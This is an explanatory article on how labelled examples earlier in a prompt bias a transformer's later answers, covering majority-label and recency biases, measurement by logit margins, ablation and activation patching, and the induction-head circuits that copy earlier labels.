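# How earlier examples in a prompt shift a transformer's later answers

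## What does it mean for earlier examples to prime a later answer?

Text before a question primes a language model when it changes the probabilities of the model's possible answers. A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. If the prompt contains several labeled items followed by an unlabeled one, the model tends to give the new item the most common label among the earlier items, even when another label fits better.

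The term "priming" comes from the psychology of language. A speaker who has just heard "The girl gave the ball to the boy" becomes more likely to say "The baker gave the cake to the lady" than "The baker gave the lady the cake". In people, this effect grows with repeated exposure and tends to fade when other material comes in between, according to *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), which applied the method to neural networks. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) measured the effect as the difference in a target sentence's log-probability after each of two different sentences. They treat it as a simple form of in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

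Priming, as defined here, can be reasonable. If three quarters of the reviews in a pile are favourable, a sensible person also leans a little toward "favourable" before reading the next one. Priming becomes a problem when that lean outweighs the content of the next review.

### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix how it computes, until it predicts well which token comes next in existing texts. In use, one pass through the network turns the tokens so far into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

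P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For two candidate answers a and b, log P(a) − log P(b) equals z(a) − z(b), so their relative probability depends only on the difference between their logits.

Each token starts as a vector, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The network multiplies the final sum at the last position by a matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits. Because the stream is a sum, the answer's logit splits into one contribution per component if one holds fixed the rescaling that the network applies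 along the way. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, computed these contributions for open models with three to four billion weights, and their sum matched the model's own logit to within 0.05 nats (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm).

Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. At position i, a head computes a query vector from the state there. From the state at each position j up to and including i it computes a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

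a(i, j) = softmax over j of (q(i) · k(j) / √d), and output(i) = (Σ a(i, j) v(j)) W

Here d is the length of the key vectors and W is the head's output matrix, which converts the average into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position i. (The query vector is different from the query at the end of a prompt, which is the item the model has to label.) Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separate from what information it carries over. A pull toward the label "positive" could therefore arise because the head attends more to the positions where that label appears, or because each of those positions contributes more when the head attends to it.

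The second part is a feed-forward layer. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. It does this at each position separately. So an early example can affect the answer at the end of the prompt only through attention heads. The best-known are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Many other heads could also contribute. Qwen3-4B, one of the models Gao and Gao analyzed, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads.

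Information also flows only forward through the prompt. The network's state at a label in the middle of the prompt depends only on that label and the text before it, so whatever the network stores there is computed without access to the item it must classify at the end.

### Eight film reviews and a ninth

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples before the item to be solved. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with short film reviews. "Subpar acting" is labeled "negative", "Beautiful film" is labeled "positive", and "Amazing" comes last without a label. The model's answer is whichever of the two labels it gives more probability as the next token. The examples don't change the model's weights. They affect the answer only through the states the network computes during that one pass, so deleting them from the prompt removes their effect.

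A longer prompt of the same kind might contain eight film reviews, six labelled "positive" and two labelled "negative", followed by a ninth review that calls the film dull and badly acted. Each labelled review is a demonstration, the ninth review is the query, and "positive" is the prevailing label. A second prompt, for comparison, has the same query after four positive and four negative demonstrations.

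The demonstrations in such a prompt show the model that the task is to label whether the reviewer liked the film, using only the words "positive" and "negative". Gao and Gao isolated this effect by using made-up labels, with "foo" for a pleasant experience and "bar" for an unpleasant one. The models could not have learned that pairing in training, yet they labelled new sentences correctly. Demonstrations also bias the answer toward some label regardless of what the query contains. Zhao and colleagues call this majority label bias when the favoured label is the most frequent one in the demonstrations.

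A model can distinguish good reviews from bad ones and still mislabel many of them because its probabilities are shifted toward one label. For one film-review prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave "positive" a high probability so often that the usual cutoff of 0.5 produced frequent false positives. With a cutoff of 0.68, the same probabilities would have classified 94% of the validation reviews correctly. The researchers attributed the shift partly to the examples in the prompt and partly to the model's existing bias toward words that were common in its training data, so only part of it counts as priming.

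### Measuring the pull

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the model gives the ninth review a P(negative) of 0.80 after the balanced demonstrations and 0.50 after the six positive and two negative ones. These are shares of the probability that the two labels hold between them, leaving out all other tokens, in the way that *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compares two versions of a sentence. The margin is the log-probability of one label minus that of the other, here

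margin = log P(negative) − log P(positive).

With balanced labels, the log-odds of "negative" are log(0.80/0.20) = log 4, or 1.39 nats. With six positive labels, they are log(0.50/0.50) = 0. The extra positive demonstrations lower the log-odds by 1.39 nats, which divides the odds of "negative" by four.

A difference of logits is a better measure here than the fall of 30 percentage points, because dividing the odds by four lowers a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. Had the model begun at 0.99, the probability would have fallen only to 0.96. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component which adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. Components add to logits, so a difference of logits comes closer to what the network does.

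A shift toward the earlier labels, as in the invented numbers, is called assimilation. If P(negative) had instead risen from 0.80 to 0.90 after the six positive reviews, the shift would have been contrast, a move away from the earlier labels. Both terms come from the psychology of judgement, and *AMEL* (2026) applies them to language models that give a verdict after a series of earlier ones. In its data, answers moved toward the earlier verdicts when those verdicts matched the correct answer for the new item, and away from them when they did not.

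One query is not enough to tell a pull from a failure to learn the task. With only two negative demonstrations, the model might simply have a poor grasp of what "negative" covers, and that too could bring the ninth review to 0.50. A favourable review as a second query separates the two cases, as these margins (again invented) show:

| Demonstrations | Margin on an unfavourable review | Margin on a favourable review |
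|---|---|---|
| Four positive, four negative | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| Six positive, two negative: a pull toward "positive" | 0 | −2.77 |
| Six positive, two negative: task poorly learned | 0 | 0 |

When earlier examples pull the model toward one answer, the scores for both queries shift in the same direction and the gap between them stays at 2.77 nats, so moving the cutoff to −1.39 would correct the answers. If the model has not learned the task, there is no gap between the scores, so no cutoff can separate the two queries.

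One-word labels such as "positive" and "negative" differ from the start, so they also avoid a problem that Jumelet and colleagues found with whole sentences. The two versions of a target sentence began with the same words, and on those words any gain for one version was automatically an equal loss for the other. About half of the sentence-level score came from words that could not yet reflect the grammatical structure under study.

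### Ablation, patching and the logit lens

The margin shows that the demonstrations shifted the answer. To find out which parts of the network caused the shift, researchers alter the network's computation as it runs.

The bluntest method is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many prompts and measures the change in the margin. If removing a head from the run with six positive labels brings the margin from 0 back up toward 1.39, the pull depended on that head. Using the average is safer than using zero, which may give later layers an input that never occurs in normal operation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, warns that zero ablation takes the network outside its usual range by construction. Any removal does some general damage, however, so Gao and Gao compare every set of heads with random sets of the same size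 from the same layers.

General damage is a particular problem for research on priming because a badly damaged model drifts toward even odds. That would move the balanced prompt's margin from 1.39 toward 0, just as in the invented example. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the log-probability of each answer separately, to see whether one label became more likely or the other only became less likely.

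Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on another prompt. For the film reviews it goes like this:

1. Build two prompts that line up token for token, one balanced and one with six positive labels, by exchanging two negative demonstrations for positive ones of equal length.
2. Run the model on one prompt and save its internal states.
3. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one state, say the output of a single head at the last position, with the saved one.
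4. Read off the margin, and repeat for the next head.

If substituting a head's output from the six-positive run into the balanced run lowers the margin from 1.39 to 1.04, that output accounts for a quarter of the pull. The method detects only effects of the differences between the two prompts. It misses components that respond to what the prompts share, such as the fact that both contain labeled film reviews, because those components do the same thing in both runs, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

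Moving a state from the six-positive run into the balanced run tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the pull. Moving a state from the balanced run into the six-positive run tests whether the state it replaces is necessary for the pull. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit that the two tests can disagree. If two heads produce the pull only when they act together, neither passes the sufficiency test alone, but both pass the necessity test. If either head can produce the pull by itself, both pass the sufficiency test and neither passes the necessity test.

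The second arrangement occurs in real networks. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a small model continues with "Mary", and certain heads copy the name into place. When researchers ablated one of these heads, a backup head that had been doing little copied the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation offset about 70% of the loss, so ablation revealed only about 30% of the head's normal effect. A small effect under ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does little in the intact network.

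Patching can show that a state is sufficient to produce the pull without showing where the pull began. For example, the state at the last position just before the unembedding carries the entire pull, because everything upstream has already flowed into it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and different ways of altering the prompt could lead to different conclusions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a reasonable standard for a strong claim about a mechanism. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to examples not used to find the mechanism.

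The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream after a middle layer, as if it were the final state, without changing the model's computation. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction on the assumption that later layers add nothing. Applying the lens at every layer to the ninth review gives a margin for each, which shows where "negative" leads and where the margin moves against it.

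Lens readings can be misleading. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, middle layers may represent things differently from the final one. The tuned lens corrects for this with a separate learned translation for each layer, but neither lens shows what causes the model's answer. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out that the unembedding can be treated as a probe, a classifier that predicts some property from internal states, and that an accurate probe does not prove that the network uses what the probe detects. If the lens showed "negative" ahead at layer 24 and level with "positive" at layer 36, one would have to patch or ablate what the late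 layers add before concluding that they had overruled a correct answer.

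## How strongly do the labels in a prompt pull the next answer?

Changing only the order of the examples in a prompt can take a model from near-chance accuracy to near the best available. Zhao and colleagues showed this in 2021 with the version of GPT-3 that has 2.7 billion weights. They gave it four labelled film reviews followed by one to label, and its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% across all the orders of the four. They traced the instability to three biases: a tendency to give the most frequent label in the prompt (majority label bias), a tendency to give the label that appeared last or nearly last (recency bias), and the model's existing preference for common words (common token bias).

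Majority label bias is easiest to see with a single demonstration, whose label is automatically the most frequent one. When Zhao and colleagues went from no demonstration to one on a task with 14 topics, GPT-3's mean accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9%. They found that such drops came from the model repeating its only example's label. More recent models can do the same. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports one-example tests on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The example's label affected how well most models did, with Mistral as the exception, and on one dataset Phi-4's answers collapsed to a single class.

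Recency bias can outweigh the pull of the majority label. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews "negative", although half of them were positive. Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect of position on factual questions, where the model could answer with any word. It repeated the answer from each of the first two demonstrations about 8 percentage points more often than was correct, compared with 14.3 points for the third and 16.1 for the fourth.

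Common token bias doesn't depend on the demonstrations. On the task with 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test set contained the same number of each. The frequency of a topic's name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often the model chose it when the prompt contained no examples.

### Preferences that exist before any example

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorts these effects by source. Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label word regardless of context, and common token bias is one cause of it. Context-label bias comes from the prompt and includes majority label bias, recency bias and the effects of the prompt's wording. Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary of the texts the model classifies. Medical descriptions, for example, are mostly about people with health problems, so ordinary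 medical words may favour "sick" over "healthy" whatever the description says.

To measure domain-label bias, Fei and colleagues replaced the query with random words. GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, had no preference between "neutral" and "hate" when the words came from general English. When they came from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, a margin of 2.94 nats. The measure compares the two cases:

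bias = ½ Σ |P(y | random English words) − P(y | random words from the task)|, with the sum running over all labels y.

For an even split on general English, this gives 0.45. Adding demonstrations did not help GPT-J on three sets of tweets with a strong bias of this kind. It scored 56.0 with no demonstrations, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with 16, on a scale from 0 to 100 that weights all classes equally.

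Only context-label bias is priming, but the choice of label words alone can decide the answer. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) gave five models with eight or nine billion weights 4 to 30 demonstrations, with the labels balanced or one example short of balanced. Two were ordinary language models, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, and three were diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several passes. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five answered "circle" almost regardless of the query. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3 gave one label at least 80% of the time for 13 of the 18 word pairs that could be scored, and Qwen3.5 did so for 7 of 20.

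In 33 of the 45 combinations of model and word pair that collapsed onto one label, the model already favoured that label without demonstrations. Accuracy alone would not reveal this collapse, because a model that always gives the same answer still scores 50% on a balanced test.

### When all eight labels are the same

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested what happens as the labels in a prompt become completely one-sided. In the main task, each prompt held eight short descriptions labelled "dog" or "cat", such as "barks, fetches sticks", followed by a description of a dog. Liu used six base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. An answer counted as correct if the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

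| Model | Correct with eight "cat" labels | Correct with balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

Accuracy tended to fall in every model as the number of "cat" labels rose. In Qwen3-8B, it dropped from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. On tasks about sentiment, temperature and size, all three models tested scored below 15% when every label was the wrong answer to the query. With four possible answers instead of two, accuracy fell from 78–92% to zero. A longer prompt did not help Pythia-1B, whose accuracy was still 0% after 16 identical labels, compared with 65% after balanced ones.

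The size of these gaps is less certain than the zeros. Four of the six models got only 51% to 60% of the dog descriptions right after balanced labels, which is close to chance, and their results varied widely between sets of prompts. For Pythia-1B on this task, Liu gives the gap between identical and balanced labels as 56, 64 and 80 points in different parts of the paper. Qwen3-8B is the clearest case because its balanced accuracy was high and stable.

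Liu counted only queries whose correct answer differed from the most common label in the prompt, since a model that always says "cat" is right about every cat. This keeps an average from hiding the effect, but the main figures therefore cannot show whether the model still told dogs from cats. Pythia models of several sizes showed the same collapse when the labels were reversed. The texts were short and artificial, most tests used ten items per class, and the paper has one author. Eight identical answers are also fair evidence that the task has only one answer, so a model that collapses at that extreme has not necessarily misread the query.

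### The last label and the pattern before it

A single correct example undid the collapse if it came last. With seven "cat" labels and then one "dog" directly before the query, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. The same example at the start of the prompt made no difference.

Liu suggests that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% to 0% because the eighth wrong label pushed the model over a threshold, but the position of the one correct example could also explain the fall. If that position varied between prompts, the model may have succeeded when the example came late and failed when it came early, averaging 42%. Removing the example would then bring accuracy to zero without any threshold in the number of labels.

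Recency bias does not explain every effect of order. When Liu strictly alternated the labels "cat" and "dog", ending on "dog", Pythia models with at least a billion weights were 72 to 81 points less accurate on dog descriptions than with shuffled labels, even though the last label was the right answer.

Guo and Yuan found a similar pattern with "true" and "false". After an even number of alternating demonstrations, ending in "false", Llama-3 favoured "true" by 3 to 4 nats. After an odd number, ending in "true", the margin was close to zero. So adding one demonstration could shift the odds by a factor of 20 or more away from that demonstration's label. Majority label bias would also have caused the opposite shift, since an odd number gave "true" a majority of one.

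Guo and Yuan leave the cause open. The simplest explanation for both results is that the models were continuing the alternation, in which "false" is followed by "true". This would also explain why they saw no such swings when they grouped the labels instead of alternating them. Giving later labels more weight would not be enough to continue the alternation, because the model also has to use which label followed which.

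### Answers the prompt never showed

Demonstrations also change which words the model is likely to answer with. Liu replaced "dog" and "cat" with the nonsense word "foo" in all eight demonstrations, and the four models tested gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability. Liu then drew the labels from five nonsense words, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", so that there was no single word to copy. Together they received 42% to 67% of the probability. "Dog", the sensible answer, received less than 0.2%.

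Liu's conclusion that the models treated the labels shown as a complete list of possible answers is too strong, because between a third and more than half of the probability went to words outside the five. The low probability of "dog" is not clear evidence of suppression either. In the version with four possible answers, the models gave the correct word a probability of at most 0.2% even without demonstrations, because the prompt didn't indicate what form the answer should take.

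A better test is to leave out one real label. Liu used "cat", "bird" and "fish" in the demonstrations and then asked about a dog. The probability of "dog" was 1.6 to 9.4 times lower than after balanced demonstrations that included it. Pythia-1B almost never chose it, but Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still ranked it first among the four animals for 44% and 46% of the queries. Appearing as a label gives a word a large advantage, but the meaning of the query can sometimes overcome it.

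The labels also affect the form of the answer. When the labels were "very positive" and "very negative", the probability that the answer began with "very" rose from under 0.1% to at least 74%, whether the labels were balanced or all the same. With the plain label "positive", that probability stayed near zero.

### Larger models and more realistic tasks

Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduces the labels' pull in some tests. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, describes a test with four film reviews in which one label appeared more often. The association between that label and the model's answer was weaker in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. In Liu's tests, two instruction-tuned models still showed gaps of 52 to 87 points when the prompt was plain text. In the chat format they were trained on, the gap shrank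 to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The answer also depends on how one measures bias. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, compared ten models on 279 tasks. One measure they used is the standard deviation of accuracy across classes, divided by overall accuracy. A model that gets 90% of positive reviews and 50% of negative ones right, with equal numbers of each, scores 0.20/0.70, or 0.29. The models scored 0.6 or more with at most two demonstrations and around 0.4 with eight, while 16 brought little or no further improvement. Instruction tuning lowered this measure but often moved the average label probabilities further from an even split. These figures include every kind of label bias, so they show that demonstrations can reduce a model's existing preferences, even though one-sided demonstrations create new ones.

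Large commercial models of 2024 showed majority label bias on medical images. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) kept the number of demonstrations constant and varied how many showed a malignant skin lesion. As that number rose, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all diagnosed malignancy more often, in a nearly linear relationship. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a similar bias on chest X-rays. Each prompt contained several questions, so part of the effect could have built up as the models answered one after another.

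They also varied the labels separately for light and dark skin. When malignant lesions were more common among the demonstrations with one skin type, the models diagnosed malignancy more often in new patients with that skin type, with a difference of up to 30 percentage points. For men and women in chest X-rays, the difference reached only about 10 points, possibly because the models were good at recognizing skin type but much worse at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray. A mechanism that raised a label by the same amount for every query could not produce such differences between groups.

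The labels can also appear to pull in only one direction. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. Each prompt contained four demonstrations labelled "Yes" or "No", and the model judged the same 200 answers from each of two datasets under every mix of labels. On one dataset, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted about 55% after balanced labels and 86% after three "Yes" labels and one "No". After one "Yes" and three "No", it accepted 58%, so the opposite imbalance produced no comparable drop. The second dataset showed the same pattern.

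Their error counts show that the extra "Yes" labels shifted the model's answers without making it better at the task. With those labels, the model accepted 94% of the answers that humans had accepted, up from 63% with one of the balanced sets, and 76% of those that humans had rejected, up from 46%. Both rates rose by about 30 percentage points, as we would expect from a pull toward one label.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned toward "Yes", so a majority of "No" labels first had to overcome that preference. But with balanced demonstrations, acceptance stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate on both datasets, which is not much of a lean. They used only one set of demonstrations for each imbalance, so the effect of the majority is hard to separate from that of the last label. The set with more "Yes" labels also had a different mix of question types. They did not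 record the margins, which would have shown how many answers were close enough to the cutoff for a small shift to change them.

The same shift has different effects on different answers. In Guo and Yuan's tests with "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3.5's margin in favour of "unsafe" stayed above 3 nats when the labels alternated, however many demonstrations there were. No order they tried made it answer "safe" for more than 3% of the queries. Reordering the demonstrations reversed which label the model favoured only for pairs where its own preference was weak.

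None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, so the size of the pull in those models remains uncertain. In the models they did test, a mechanism has to account for four findings:

- A label usually becomes more likely as more demonstrations carry it, and its frequency among demonstrations similar to the query can matter separately.
- A late demonstration can outweigh several earlier ones, although an alternating pattern can push the answer away from the last label.
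- Words shown as labels gain probability even when they are meaningless, while a suitable word that was never shown can still win.
- The same labels can reverse an answer when the model is nearly undecided and leave it unchanged when the model strongly prefers one label.

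## How does a transformer copy what followed an earlier match?

A text that mentions "Mrs Dursley" once will probably mention her again, so "Dursley" is a good guess after the next "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", an induction head attends to "Dursley", the token right after the first "Mrs", and raises its logit. This works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in training.

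A single head can't do this. It has to attend to "Dursley", but a key vector computed from "Dursley" alone contains no information about the "Mrs" before it, so an earlier layer has to add that information. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes induction as the work of two heads in different layers, and it reports finding no induction heads in one-layer models.

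### The two heads, step by step

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, divides the process into four operations. For the sequence A B C A, where the model has to predict the fifth token, they are:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it, whatever token stands there.
2. The head copies that token into the state at its own position. It uses a separate part of the residual stream, so position 2 now holds both its own token, B, and a record of its predecessor, A.
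3. In a later layer, the induction head at the last position compares the current token, A, with all these records and finds a match at position 2.
4. The induction head copies B into the state at the last position, which raises B's logit.

With invented scores of 5 for a match and 0 for anything else, the third step looks like this:

| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score against the current token, A |
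|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 |

The softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 0.98, so the head's output is almost entirely a copy of B. If a match scored only 1, the weight would be 0.48 and the head would mix B with the other tokens.

The third step depends on the head's query and key matrices, and the fourth on its value and output matrices. Olsson and colleagues point out that the attended token is almost irrelevant to the query and key matrices but essential to the value and output matrices. The head would attend to position 2 just as strongly if that position held a token other than B, because the record of A attracts the attention. Elhage and colleagues found that when no record matches, an induction head attends to the first token of the text and has no effect.

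Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first A to the second A, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one to find B.

### How the heads form in training

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 in a model with two layers and no feed-forward parts, which was small enough that they could work out the mechanism from its weights. A year later, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 nats until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4 nats in both small and large models, and it stayed there. Induction heads formed during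 the same period. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". After induction heads had formed, the model gave this first "Mrs Potter" a lower probability than before. It's only one passage, but it shows assimilation, since copying the earlier continuation made the correct one less likely.

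Two things that appear together in training need not depend on each other, so Olsson and colleagues tried to move one of them. They gave each head a learned number s between 0 and 1 and replaced every key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

new k(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

When the architecture was changed so that each key contained information about the preceding token without help from an earlier layer, even one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. Removing heads from trained models gave the most direct evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For small models with feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues were confident that the heads contributed, but considered the evidence that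 they accounted for most in-context learning only suggestive.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no experiments that removed heads from large models, so its case for induction heads in those models rests on timing, examples and analogy with small models. The paper also raises the plausible alternative that other pairs of heads that work together across layers might form during the same period of training, and could matter more than induction heads in large models.

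How useful induction is depends on how the training text repeats itself. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that two properties of this repetition strongly affect the formation of induction heads. The first is frequency, the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same text. The second is reliability, the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. If four of ten tokens are repeats and two of those four have the same successor as last time, the frequency is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5. The paper also reports that a simple equation using the batch size and the length of the training texts predicts when the heads form, whatever the size of the model.

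### Removing induction heads from Llama-3 and InternLM2

Labelling a query after a few demonstrations is a different ability from predicting the 500th token of a text. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested this ability in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They fed each model a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times and scored every head by how much it attended to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. They then ablated the highest-scoring heads and, for comparison, randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

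In one task, the model had to label strings such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and strings without a repetition as "Bar". In another, "Foo" stood for a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations, where guessing would give 50%:

| Task and model | Intact | Without top 1% of heads | Without top 3% | Without a random 3% |
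|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Removing about ten induction heads, or 1% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, also hurt performance on most ordinary classification tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten demonstrations improved accuracy over none. On telling subjective from objective sentences, removing induction heads shrank this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews, removing induction heads shrank it by 113%, so the model did worse with demonstrations than without them. Hate-speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

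In the letter task, an induction head could help without reading a label. The second X in "X H X H" matches the first, so the head could help detect the repetition inside the string. To test what the heads were doing, Crosbie and Shutova left them in place and blocked part of their attention. In the letter tasks, they blocked attention between fixed parts of the prompt, such as from one colon to the labels after earlier colons. With 3% of the heads restricted this way, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell to 58.7%, and InternLM2-20B's fell to 61.2%, lower than when its heads were removed entirely. Detecting repetition inside the string therefore can't be the whole explanation for how the heads help.

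These experiments show that the heads help the model label correctly, but they don't measure how much the heads contribute to the model's tendency to favor the most common label, because Crosbie and Shutova balanced the labels in their demonstrations. They also note that ablation can't rule out other mechanisms that matter as much. With balanced labels, a head that merely copied labels in proportion to their number would have copied "Foo" and "Bar" about equally, which wouldn't have helped with the query. These heads, or others that depend on them, must therefore be more selective.

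### Approximate matches

In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copy random sequences exactly but also match tokens that are only similar. Given a pair A\* B\* earlier in the text and a current token A that resembles A\*, such a head promotes a B that resembles B\*. At each word of a translation, one of these heads attended to the word in the other language that came next in meaning. This may be because earlier layers represent an English word and its French equivalent in similar ways, so comparing queries and keys produces a match.

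Another of these heads performed a task close to few-shot classification. Each line of the prompt contained words that fit one of four patterns, followed by a colon and the pattern's number. From the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which had the same pattern, rather than to "grey bird", which shared a word but not the pattern. On similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Crosbie and Shutova's word pairs also required approximate matching, since no demonstration reused the query's words.

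Heads also differ in how much they copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) used activation patching to separate token copiers from concept copiers in Llama-2-7B. When the model was about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into three tokens, token copiers attended to the word's first token, while concept copiers attended to its last and raised the probability of tokens beyond the next one. A high score for copying random tokens therefore isn't enough to determine everything a head copies, or what it matches on.

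### Copying in proportion to frequency

Often the current token has occurred several times with different successors. Induction heads can then act as counters. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself. If every set of probabilities is equally likely at the outset, the best estimate that token j follows token i is

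P(j after i) = (c(i, j) + 1) / (N(i) + k)

where c(i, j) is the number of times j has followed i so far, N(i) is the number of times anything has followed i, and k is the number of different tokens. With two tokens, if six of eight earlier occurrences of A had B after them, the estimate for B is 7/10.

The trained models came close to this optimum. The first layer attended to the previous token, and the second spread its attention over all the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. If six of eight such tokens are B, three quarters of the head's output comes from B. During training, the models first gave all tokens the same probability, then predicted each token by its frequency in the sequence, and later abruptly began to take the current token into account.

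The model still has to turn this kind of average into a prediction. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) notes that a linear transformation of the frequencies isn't enough in principle, because the output has to be log-probabilities. A head that only adds its average to the residual stream changes the logits in proportion to the frequencies rather than their logarithms.

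D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, extended the account to contexts of several tokens. Their circuit compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position s, and counts partial matches as well as complete ones:

w(s) = exp(sum of β(r) over the places r where the two contexts agree)

P(m) = (e^κ/|V| + sum of w(s) over positions that hold m) / (e^κ + sum of all w(s))

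Each β(r) determines how much agreement at place r counts, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and κ determines how much attention goes to a special token at the start of the sequence. Very large values of β make the circuit count only exact matches, while with smaller values partial matches also contribute. Attention to the start token has the same effect as adding a small constant to every count, which keeps a few observations from producing extreme probabilities. Trained transformers showed the attention patterns this construction predicts, though only on artificial sequences.

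### What a literal copier would do with eight film reviews

Suppose each demonstration in the prompt with six positive and two negative reviews consists of "Review:", the text, "Sentiment:" and the label. The query ends in "Sentiment:", so the current token is a colon, like the token before each label. An induction head that matches only this token attends equally to all eight labels, whatever the ninth review contains. It also attends to the first word of each of the nine reviews, because those words follow a colon too.

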